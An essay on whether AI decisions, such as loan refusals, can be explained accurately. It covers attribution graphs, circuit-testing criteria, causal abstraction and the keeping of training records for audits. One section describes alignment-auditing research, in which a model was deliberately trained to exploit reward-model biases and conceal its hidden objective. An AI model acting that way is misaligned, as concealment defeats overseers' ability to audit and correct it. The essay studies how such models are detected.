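An explanation short enough to read has to leave out nearly everything a language model did to reach its decision. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that, for certain decisions by advanced AI systems, no method will ever produce an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible.

One of his examples is a lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant. The lender could report all hundred facts and all the weights, but that would only copy the network, and the applicant would learn little from it. The lender could instead name the one or two facts that counted most, but that would be inaccurate, he says, because the others contributed too, and the decision might have been different without them.

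He supports this with a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. A model and its data can be written as one long string, and some strings have no shorter equivalent. An AI system could make only decisions known to be explainable, but then it would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

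The counting argument shows that some strings can't be shortened, but it doesn't show that a particular trained network is one of them. Suppose the mortgage network gave one point for each of a hundred conditions and approved anyone with 51. "Each condition is worth a point, and you had 50" would then be short and exact. If every condition had its own weight and the weights followed no pattern, no sentence of that length could replace the list. How short an exact explanation can be therefore depends on how much regularity training leaves in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network can handle new cases only because it has picked up some of the structure in its training data, and that things are compressible because they have structure. They accept that networks also memorise answers and use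 faulty shortcuts, and they call it a conjecture that people can understand what a network has learned.

Our applicant doesn't need a copy of the process. "Nobody who lacks both a steady income and savings gets a loan" is exactly true and takes one line, though it leaves out the points and the threshold. In his own mortgage example, Yampolskiy treats leaving something out as a kind of inaccuracy. This weakens the reply he could make, that his target is superintelligent systems working in unrestricted domains, though he does grant that a program for tic-tac-toe is fully explainable. His argument is strong against a law that demands the whole process in a form people can follow, but much weaker against one that demands a true answer to a particular question. Some decisions, however, may have no short answer even to a particular question.

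### True but incomplete

An explanation can be sound, meaning that nothing in it is false, even if it is far from complete. "Income and debts counted for more than anything else" could be sound for the mortgage network, even though it omits 98 facts. "We refused you because of your income and debts" is riskier, because most readers will conclude that nothing else mattered.

A legislature could therefore require explanations to be sound and decide separately how complete they must be. This would be easy to apply to the lender's rule, because deleting one true sentence from an explanation of it leaves the others true. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the methods that make its computation readable also change it, so a simplification can make an explanation false as well as incomplete. Attribution graphs, one of which traced the model's answer in the rigged-tool case, are a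 useful example because their developers at Anthropic measured much of what the graphs leave out.

### How an attribution graph is built

Single neurons rarely have a single meaning, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of each of the model's feed-forward layers. Its units are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. Training penalises the transcoder for using many features at once, so only a small number are active on any token. In the largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5, about 235 of the 30 million features were active per token.

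Putting the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model. It is a rough substitute. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of test prompts, which the researchers had picked to exclude the easiest predictions. They then patch the replacement for the one prompt they want to explain, by adding back whatever the features missed at each layer:

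layer's real output = output of the features + error

The patched replacement model also keeps the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, fixed at their values from the original run. Its output on that prompt is guaranteed by construction to match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The graph has a node for every active feature, every token of the prompt, every error term and each likely output. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

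strength(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune. They convert the arrows into each node to shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether an arrow pushes up or down. If a feature supplies 60% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 50% of the input to the answer, that path has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the answer. By default they keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the total, and then thin out the arrows in a similar way.

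### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

In the graph, features for Dallas feed into features for Texas. These combine with features for the word "capital" to promote features that make the model write "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When the researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model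 answered "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence for the intermediate step. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California. Šekrst and Geld treat this experiment as the best available standard for testing an explanation, because the result came from the original model and could have contradicted the graph. They add that the features switched on and off still come from the substitute model.

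The two-step account is incomplete. The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas features to Austin features, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the reasoning. It is accurate, as far as anyone can tell, to say that the model worked out the state and then named its capital, but it would be false to say that it got to Austin only that way.

Another of their examples shows that a true explanation can be badly misleading about which causes mattered most. The researchers studied a version of the model that its developers had deliberately trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which are systems that score answers during training. One of these was a bias towards recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the biases contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables".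 But several other paths that bypassed those features contributed more. Training had apparently also given the model a simple habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up. Someone who saw only the suppression experiment could easily have concluded that the model's hidden goal of exploiting the biases fully explained its answer.

An auditor examining a loan refusal might similarly find that an employment gap contributed to it, confirm this with an intervention, and never learn that the applicant's postcode contributed more.

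### What pruning costs

Ameisen and colleagues report that default pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about a five-hundredth of the arrows, and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. They measure that share with a completeness score, which is roughly the proportion of the input to important nodes that comes from features in the graph instead of from errors or pruned nodes. For a prompt in which the 18-layer model had to complete the abbreviation of "International Advanced Security Group", the score fell like this:

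| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 loses only 17 percentage points, but 55 nodes is still far more than a person can hold in mind, and this was an easy prompt. Pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers therefore group related features by hand and draw a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes, which is the version people read. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as one that detects that a sum is a maths problem.

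The score also depends on which influence it counts. On one prompt the completeness score was 0.80, but a stricter measure gave 0.61 because it counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error. Like the variance explained by a verbaliser, neither figure is the percentage of the decision that has been explained.

Simplifying can also make a graph less sound. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A graph built from a cross-layer transcoder merged these into one early step, which made it much easier to read but hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the original model has that loop, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

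Larger transcoders reproduce more of the model's activations, but there were signs that they responded slightly less like the original model when the researchers disturbed them. Their features are also narrower. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. A smaller transcoder would give broader features, which are easier to build an explanation from, but it would capture less of the computation.

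The labels can also be wrong. In a study of two-digit addition, researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 possible sums, and found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from examples of ordinary text. For example, they thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A feature that seems to mean "unreliable borrower" can't be checked against every possible case in this way.

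Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that success rate, a lender that refused 1,000 people a month would spend 250 to 500 expert hours on the 250 refusals it could explain, and more on the other 750. Loan applications would probably be harder, because graphs grow with the length of the prompt and each graph explains only one token of the reply.

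The transcoder must also be trained, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes roughly 3,800 hours on a high-end chip for a model with 9 billion weights. This training is done only once, and a lender may not have to do it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes tools that let outsiders make attribution graphs for popular models whose weights are public. An auditor can't make these graphs for a model that she can reach only through its developer's website.

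### Gaps that the score doesn't show

Even without pruning, the original graphs showed what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to the token "B" but left out the only interesting part, which was how the model knew that option B, 1945, was correct.

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap. A model sets how strongly one token draws on another by multiplying numbers computed from the two tokens. The researchers broke that product down into contributions from pairs of features, one from each token. In the quiz question, certain attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) drew more strongly on tokens with a "correct answer" feature.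 When the researchers weakened that feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly.

To make the calculation manageable, the improved method replaces cross-layer transcoders with a different way of finding features. As a result, the influence of one feature on another through the feed-forward layers is no longer a simple product, and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. The method also doesn't automatically show why a model ignored a token. An applicant may want to know this if the model ignored the last sentence of her letter, which explained her employment gap.

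An ordinary graph also leaves out inactive features, which can be part of the explanation. Claude Haiku 3.5 has features that make it decline to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. When the model makes something up about a person whose name it recognises, part of the explanation is that these features were inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Similarly, a lender's model might refuse an applicant because a feature that usually favours applicants did not respond to the way she described her job. To find that, an auditor would have to compare her application with a successful one.

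Sometimes an explanation consists mostly of error terms. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The decision on an unusual application, perhaps from someone writing in a second language, might be just as hard to trace.

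These gaps explain why Anthropic makes modest claims about its own method. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts. Lindsey and colleagues think the method would very likely miss computation that matters for safety, so a search that found no problem would do little to reassure them.

### Testing whether a circuit is enough

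A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out some behaviour. Researchers who identify one are claiming that the rest of the network can be left out, and they test this by switching parts off. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out three criteria that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the notation used here, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F measures how well a set of parts does the task with everything else off. M∖K is the model without the parts in K.

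- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K of other parts for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness here means only that the circuit performs as well as the model, which is a narrower meaning than elsewhere in the field. The circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike after losing the same parts. It is minimal if each of its parts makes a difference in at least some circumstances.

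Suppose the lender's software works out every decision twice. Route one adds up the applicant's points, route two looks her up in a table, and the software approves her if either route does. Let F be the share of the 16 kinds of applicant that are decided correctly. Route one gets all 16 right, so a circuit containing only route one is faithful. If route one is switched off, that circuit has nothing left and refuses everyone, which is correct for 9 of the 16 kinds, but the full software still gets all 16 right through route two. F now differs by 7/16 between the two, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. A circuit containing both routes is complete, and it is also minimal because removing either route changes F a lot once the other is off.

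If both routes used the applicant's postcode, a lender who knew only about route one could remove the postcode there and believe that the problem was solved. Real models also seem to have backup routes. In one experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to interfere with between 3% and 10% of a model's attention heads to stop it from repeating a name. They suspect that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops contributing, because they had to interfere with fewer than half as many heads when they held the others fixed.

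Meeting one criterion can make another harder to meet, and sometimes no circuit meets all three. Checking every set K is also impractical, because a circuit with 55 parts has about 36 quadrillion subsets, so search programs approximate the answer. Researchers can also turn a part "off" in different ways, by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues in which seemingly insignificant choices like this had a large effect on faithfulness scores. If a law required 90% faithfulness without specifying the procedure, a lender could choose whichever procedure gave the highest score.

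### Swapping parts between cases

Causal abstraction is a stricter test because it checks the steps of an explanation as well as its result. A researcher writes a simple explanation of the process and assigns each variable in the explanation to a separate group of the network's parts. The explanation passes if intervening on one of its variables always has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network.

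Suppose the lender's software stores two numbers, one for the points from income and a clean record and one for the points from the job and savings. For our applicant, these are 3 and 2. An auditor replaces the 3 with a 4, the value from another applicant, who has a steady income and a past default. Her account of the software predicts a total of 4 + 2 = 6 and therefore an approval, and the software does approve.

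The test can expose a wrong account that gets every ordinary case right. Suppose the auditor believes that the first number covers income and the job, and the second covers the clean record and savings. Her totals match the real ones, so she would predict all 16 decisions correctly. She then takes someone who has every good fact except a steady income, and replaces their first number with that of an applicant whose only good fact is a long-held job. She expects the total to stay at 2 + 4 = 6 and the software to approve. But the first number drops to 0, the total is 3, and the software refuses.

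The Texas and California experiment was a swap of this kind. It tested the account at one variable, while a full test would cover every variable and a wide range of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test on 20 prompts, removing each feature in a graph in turn and comparing the effect on later features with the effect the graph implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the procedure nearly guarantees that a feature's direct effects match the graph. Only the indirect effects test the graph, and an explanation with several steps depends on them.

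### Two accounts of the same system

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same test. Consider a second table of points for the lender, with a threshold of 5 in place of 6:

| Fact | Actual points | Alternative points |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 4 | 3 |
| No past default | 3 | 2 |
| Long-held job | 2 | 2 |
| Savings | 1 | 1 |
| Needed for approval | 6 | 5 |

The two tables give the same decision for all 16 kinds of applicant, but only one gives a clean record more weight than a long-held job. Swapping the stored numbers between applicants does not show which table the software uses, because each swap produces a combination of facts that some applicant could have had, and the tables give the same decision for all of those. An auditor of this software could simply read the stored total and see a 5 where the other table would give a 4. An auditor could not simply do this in a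 neural network, because nobody has labelled the numbers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that analysed the same algorithmic task, Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024. Their explanations of the same model both appeared valid, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other.

Causal abstraction has a further weakness if an auditor may match the account to the network in any way. Someone could claim that the lender's software has already decided the case when a clerk enters the four facts. He defines a variable called "verdict" and says that the four facts together represent it. Whenever he replaces them with another applicant's facts, the decision changes to that applicant's verdict, as his account predicts. His account passes every test, but only because his translation from facts to verdict already computes the decision that the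 software computes later. A requirement would have to limit how complicated such a translation may be.

One answer is that a network has only one true explanation, however many accounts pass a given test. In their other paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the ur-explanation, the idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is then faithful to the degree that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs is not enough. This would rule out the alternative table, since its totals don't match the stored ones. It is a sensible goal, but it gives an auditor no way to recognise the right explanation when all the ones she has fit the activations about equally well.

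The choice between the two tables may not matter to our applicant, because both give the same answer to every question about her own four facts. It can matter to the lender. If the lender added a fifth fact worth 2 points, someone with only that fact, a long-held job and savings would have 5 points, and would fail under the actual rule but pass under the alternative. Explanations that are interchangeable for the applicant can therefore lead a developer to opposite conclusions about a change.

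### Choosing between accounts

When tests don't settle the matter, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow criteria from the philosophy of science. An explanation must first describe real parts of the model, give a chain of causes, and make predictions that could fail. After that, they put most weight on whether it is simple, fruitful and hard to vary.

A fruitful account also predicts things that it was not made to explain, as the fifth fact would show for the two tables. An account is hard to vary if no small change improves the balance between its accuracy and its complexity:

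score = log(probability of the observed decisions, given the account) − complexity of the account

This gives a rough way to decide whether an exception is worth mentioning. Suppose a short account of a lending model gives each of 100 actual decisions a probability of 90%, and describing an exception would raise this to 95%. With logarithms to base 2, the first term rises from −15.2 to −7.4, a gain of 7.8. If describing the exception takes 10 bits, it isn't worth including for 100 decisions, but it is for 1,000, where the gain is 78.

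The formula weighs every decision equally. If the exception is that the model refuses people from one small ethnic group, the formula may leave it out because it affects too few decisions, even though it would be the most important fact about the model. A lender should therefore not use a formula like this to decide what to tell a regulator.

A simpler explanation can also be wrong, as the alternative table is. It uses smaller numbers than the actual table and treats two facts alike, so it is simpler by most measures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field has not settled how to measure simplicity, and they regard their criteria as signs of truth, not proof. They rate circuits well on accuracy but poorly on fruitfulness and on unification, which means explaining many behaviours with the same few parts. They rate compact proofs highest of the four methods they compare, because these reward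 accuracy and simplicity together.

### Saying what is missing

A requirement that allows incomplete explanations could still oblige the lender to say what it left out. For the lender's rule, one more sentence would be enough to tell the applicant what was omitted and why it doesn't matter in her case: "We left out your clean record and your job because they could not have changed this result while you had neither a steady income nor savings."

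The shorter reason, "because you have no steady income", would need a different addition. It leaves out the applicant's savings, which rarely matter but were decisive in her case. The lender should therefore check whether an omission matters in the case it is explaining, as well as on average.

A lender can't prove that the parts of an application omitted from an explanation could never change a language model's decision, but it can estimate how often replacing them does so by sampling. An auditor could ask for the same test inside the network, keeping the activations included in the explanation and replacing the others. The report should give the number of runs, where the replacement material came from and how the lender switched parts off, since the result depends on all of these. It should also say what any percentage measures.

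The lender should list separately any parts that the method could not examine. If a graph took the attention patterns as given, or traced the refusal back to error terms, the lender doesn't know whether those parts mattered, and should say so rather than include them with the things that made little difference.

An explanation can reasonably leave out ordinary facts that have little influence on decisions. A lender might, for example, omit any that change fewer than one decision in a hundred. But it should not apply this cut-off to race, to a postcode that stands in for race, or to anything else the law forbids it to use. It would have to test the effect of each of these separately and report the result, however small.

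## Accounts of how a decision process arose in training

The lender could reasonably leave out of our applicant's letter how the analyst arrived at the points in its rule, because the same points would have led to the same refusal regardless. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of a trained network can likewise leave out the network's training history.

### Why history might add nothing

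Once training is over, a model's output depends on its weights, its input and the random draw of tokens. Training can affect a decision only through the weights it left behind:

P(output | input, weights, history) = P(output | input, weights)

Someone who knows a model's weights and input can't predict its decision any better by learning how training produced those weights. If two developers reached identical weights by different routes, their models would have the same probability of refusing any given applicant. Biologists also treat how an organ works and how it develops as separate questions, and a surgeon can repair a heart valve without knowing how it formed in the embryo.

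This argument is sound, but it applies to someone who knows the weights and can work out what they do, which nobody can do for a large language model. People have only partial explanations, and if "a partial explanation" replaces "weights" in the equation, the two sides may no longer be equal. The training history can then supply information that the explanation lacks.

An account of how a decision process arose can help an auditor choose between explanations that fit the decisions equally well. If she couldn't tell from the decisions alone whether the lender used its actual table of points or the alternative one, she could look for the analyst's notes.

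A rule's history can also show where it is likely to go wrong. Suppose the analyst fitted the points to old loans, and almost none of those borrowers worked on commission. There would then be little evidence for penalizing the unsteady income of an applicant who has earned commission at one firm for ten years. The weights determine what the rule does, but they do not show whether it suits the people the lender applies it to. The lender could discover the problem by lending to such applicants and seeing who repaid, but knowing the history would let it spot the risk earlier.

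### The cuckoo's egg

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, criticises research that looks only at finished networks. Researchers find a tidy structure and think of a purpose for it, but the network may not use it. Saphra compares this to how Europeans thought for centuries that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in her nest was a gracious host, because she fed the chick more eagerly than her own. It was hard to see that the cuckoo was fooling her without considering how its behaviour evolved.

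Some structures may be left over from an earlier stage of training, as the human tailbone is left over from evolution. Others may be side effects that never had a use. Saphra thinks leftovers are plausible in language models because the models change so much during training. Early on, they predict from short runs of words, and they show linguistic patterns only later.

To check whether a network uses a structure, researchers usually intervene on that structure. Saphra agrees that causal claims need interventions, but she points out that an intervention may test only one kind of behaviour. It can also put the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training, where the network may behave erratically whether or not it normally uses the structure.

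*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misleading structure. Some neurons respond to only one class of output, and researchers once hoped that such neurons would make networks easy to interpret. In 2021 Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons damage performance, and two years later Ranadive and colleagues showed that they were a remnant of early training. This supports Saphra's warning about tidy structures, but Leavitt and Morcos found the damage without knowing the neurons' history, which only explained it later.

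Saphra doesn't claim that every explanation needs a history. She writes that even ancient people could tell that eyes see and hearts pump blood, though her list also includes the mistaken "brains are refrigerators". Researchers can likewise tell from a finished network that a neuron responds to a certain property. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), she made a stronger claim, adapted from a line about biology and evolution, that "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the basic method for adjusting a network's weights in training. Her more modest claim, that history can clarify what a structure means, is easier to defend.

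Biderman, Saphra and colleagues also argue that an account of training can apply to every model the training produces, while an account of one set of weights applies only to that model. They accept that it is useful to ask why a model gave a certain output, for instance when a company has to show compliance. But they consider that question more limited, and think it is more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour. A refused loan applicant is asking about a single output, but an auditor whose lender replaces its model every few months has more use for an account of why the behaviour developed.

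An auditor who knew what a part of a network did when it formed could be wrong about what it does now, because parts can change function or be replaced by others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes research in which an algorithm stayed the same during training while the parts of the network that carried it out changed.

### Following a structure through training

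A retrospective account usually starts with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves at intervals during training. Saphra advises researchers to repeat any analysis of a finished model on several checkpoints. Outsiders can do this for a few model families, such as Pythia, whose developers have published both checkpoints and training text.

Her own research shows what this extra step can reveal. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that handled new cases differently. The researchers suspected that each run had become trapped in one cluster, but the models in the worse cluster might just have been slower to reach the better one. The researchers couldn't tell which from the finished models, so they looked at checkpoints from earlier in training. Models near the centre of either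 cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which supported their suspicion, although some models did move to the better cluster.

A common way to test whether two models are connected is to mix their weights, θ₁ and θ₂, in every proportion:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1

Two models are connected if mixtures of them make hardly more errors than the originals. Barez and colleagues describe how Frankle and colleagues used this test in 2020 to find out when in training the outcome is settled. They restarted training several times from the same checkpoint, changing only the random noise. Runs restarted early could end up unconnected, while those restarted later tended to stay connected, so by then the noise no longer made much difference to the outcome.

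The best-studied structure in language models is probably the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Harlow Castings" appears in an applicant's letter and "Harlow" appears again later, an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Harlow" and makes "Castings" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form abruptly, early in training, at the same time as the model gets better at learning from its prompt.

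Later research complicated this account. In experiments with synthetic data, the ability to learn from the prompt appeared and then faded while the model's overall performance was still improving. In 2025 Yin and Steinhardt found that some induction heads turn into a different kind of head, which the model comes to rely on mainly when it learns a task from examples in the prompt. An explanation based on a mid-training checkpoint could therefore be accurate for that checkpoint but wrong about the model the lender uses.

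Two things that appear together may have a common cause. In their research on grammar, Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure, and that the models' grammar improves sharply afterwards. To rule out a common cause, the researchers changed when the representation appeared, and confirmed that it caused the improvement.

The researchers in these studies knew what they were looking for, but in 2025 Wang and colleagues tried to do without that knowledge. They followed each attention head of a small two-layer transformer through training, using a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. It roughly reflects how much worse the model gets when that head's weights are disturbed. The curves for different heads diverged during training, and heads that did the same kind of job had similarly shaped curves. Heads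 with low values tended to follow simple procedures, such as induction or matching brackets, while those with high values tended to memorise multigrams, which are common sequences whose words need not be adjacent, such as "neither" and "nor".

The researchers then calculated the measure on particular kinds of text to see what each head specialised in. On computer code, disturbing the induction heads did much more harm than disturbing the multigram heads in the first layer. They also found a previously undocumented multigram circuit. The method takes a lot of computing power, and so far researchers have used it only on toy models.

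Researchers know more about the order in which larger models learn things than about how they learn each one. According to Barez and colleagues, features for single tokens and surface patterns appear before features for abstract meanings. Models learn grammar early and quickly but accumulate facts slowly, and a review by Kendiukhov (2025) describes two phases of knowledge acquisition. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that a model's predictions first match the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples.

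Knowing when a feature formed might help an auditor who has found one that seems to represent "unreliable borrower". If it formed very early, when surface patterns were also forming, she might suspect that it responds to spelling or stock phrases, and test that. She would first have to find the same feature in earlier checkpoints, which is difficult because training rearranges how a network stores information, so a probe built for one checkpoint works less well on another.

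### Searching the training text

Checkpoints can show when a structure appeared, but identifying the text that produced it requires looking at the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, searches a model's training text for the longest passages that also occur word for word in its output.

A lender who searched a model's training data for text matching a refusal letter would probably find "we regret to inform you" many times, which might explain the letter's wording but not the decision. A match also doesn't show that the model learned the passage from that document. Biderman and colleagues cite research on models that seemed to have memorised a text after seeing it once but had often reconstructed it from a template or common patterns.

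An exact search would also miss a pattern spread over many differently worded texts. If thousands of forum posts described people on commission as bad borrowers, the model could learn to treat our applicant as a bad risk without repeating a sentence from them. Researchers can look for such effects with methods that estimate how much each training example influenced an output, but these need much more computation. People often do better by inspecting the data for a particular fault, if they have some idea what it is.

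### A Russian reply to an English question

Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbaliser to investigate. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the user's mention of vodka did not seem to be the cause. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

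They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The language the model eventually used came up well before the switch, while other foreign languages were almost never mentioned. The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language.

This suggested a specific fault in the training data. If examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, a model could learn to guess the user's native language from faint clues and reply in it. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

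The descriptions had shown that the model was guessing at the user's language, but they couldn't show whether it had learned this from faulty examples or from ordinary multilingual text. Developers who know the source can decide what to remove and which other languages to check. The researchers still needed the descriptions to know what to look for, though. Finding the mismatched pairs also doesn't prove that they caused the switching, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report training a model without the pairs to see if the switching stopped.

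Researchers used the same approach when Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a maths problem although its own working kept arriving at 24. They already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and the verbaliser helped them trace the behaviour to its origin in the training data.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In both of these cases, the investigators worked for the company that had the data. To test whether an auditor could explain how a decision process arose without that data, researchers need a model whose training history they know and the auditor doesn't. Marks and colleagues built one in 2025, the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient.

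To set up an auditing game, researchers first trained a language model on text that included invented documents about an academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, including a harmless preference for chocolate and an aversion to suggesting that people see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor wins the game by discovering the single motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

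According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier success at the auditing game "crucially relied on training data access", even when auditors also had tools for examining the model's activations. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues had AI agents play the game. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text did not include the invented documents. The first autoencoder appeared to reveal the model's internal state, but may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the model's training data.

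For the 2026 follow-up, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a verbaliser only on general text and gave it to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read the verbaliser's descriptions of the model's activations, which called the chocolate an instance of a known reward-model bias. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the verbaliser, and under 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools.

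This result gives some support to the view that history is redundant. The verbaliser's training text contained none of the invented documents, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it inherited whatever the model's weights had retained from them. An auditor whose verbaliser came from a different model could not rely on this.

In the same experiment, the history was much easier to find in the data. Agents that could search only the model's early training text, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with the verbaliser and no data failed at least 85% of the time. The results also depended on the layer, as verbalisers trained on a later one often mentioned individual biases but not the idea of a reward model that connected them.

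Agents that had both the early text and the data from later stages of training did worse than agents that had only the early text, because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and spent most of their time there. An auditor who receives all the data at once could make the same mistake.

The success rates depend on what counts as a win. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports using instructions that the researchers had adjusted to match their own judgements of 22 reports. An agent could win by showing that the model recognised its behaviour as a set of documented biases, without finding the documents that had taught the model this. The verbaliser also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. Anthropic calls the game a toy model, and says that in real cases the data responsible may be extremely rare, or there may be no specific data responsible.

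### What the developer has to keep

An auditor can't rely on recovering lost training data from the finished model, so if a developer has deleted the data, the auditor may never be able to establish what was in it. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments by Duan and colleagues, who tested methods for telling whether a given text had been in the Pythia models' training data and found that the methods barely did better than guessing.

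The developer therefore needs to keep the text exactly as the model received it, including the prompts and responses from later training. It should also record how it altered the text. A note that someone had translated the prompts but not the responses would have exposed the fault behind the Russian replies much sooner. The developer should label each item with its stage of training so that an auditor can search the stages separately.

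The order of the data matters because examples that a model sees later in training have more influence on it. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse how much an example would matter if the developer reshuffled the data and trained again with how much it contributed to the model in the actual training run. To explain a refusal by one particular model, an auditor needs to know about the actual run, including the order in which the model saw the data.

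In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own outputs, which disappear unless the developer saves them. The developer should keep these outputs, their scores, and the version of the reward model or other software that gave the scores. Without these records, an auditor could see that a model had come to favour chocolate but couldn't tell whether it had been rewarded for doing so.

The developer has to save checkpoints often enough to capture abrupt changes. At two bytes per weight, a copy of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model takes up 3.2 terabytes, so 200 checkpoints would need 640 terabytes. Storing them would cost little compared with training the model. To restart training from a checkpoint, the developer would also need the training code, its settings, the random seeds and the running totals that the software uses to adjust the weights.

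Training data can contain private or copyrighted material, so the developer may be unable to publish these records. It could instead let an auditor search them at the developer's premises. A lender that licenses a finished model won't have them, but it can keep the examples it used to adapt the model and record which version made each decision. If the lender doesn't record the version and the developer later replaces the model, nobody may be able to tell which training run produced the model that refused our applicant.

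## Answers about other inputs, and whether they are required

A refused applicant with no access to the developer's records can still ask what the model would have decided if her application had been different, for example if she had had savings. This is a counterfactual question, and a counterfactual explanation is a statement that answers one. Some philosophers think an explanation that supports no answers to such questions explains nothing. If they are right, any law that requires an explanation also requires these answers.

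### The case that explaining means answering "what if"

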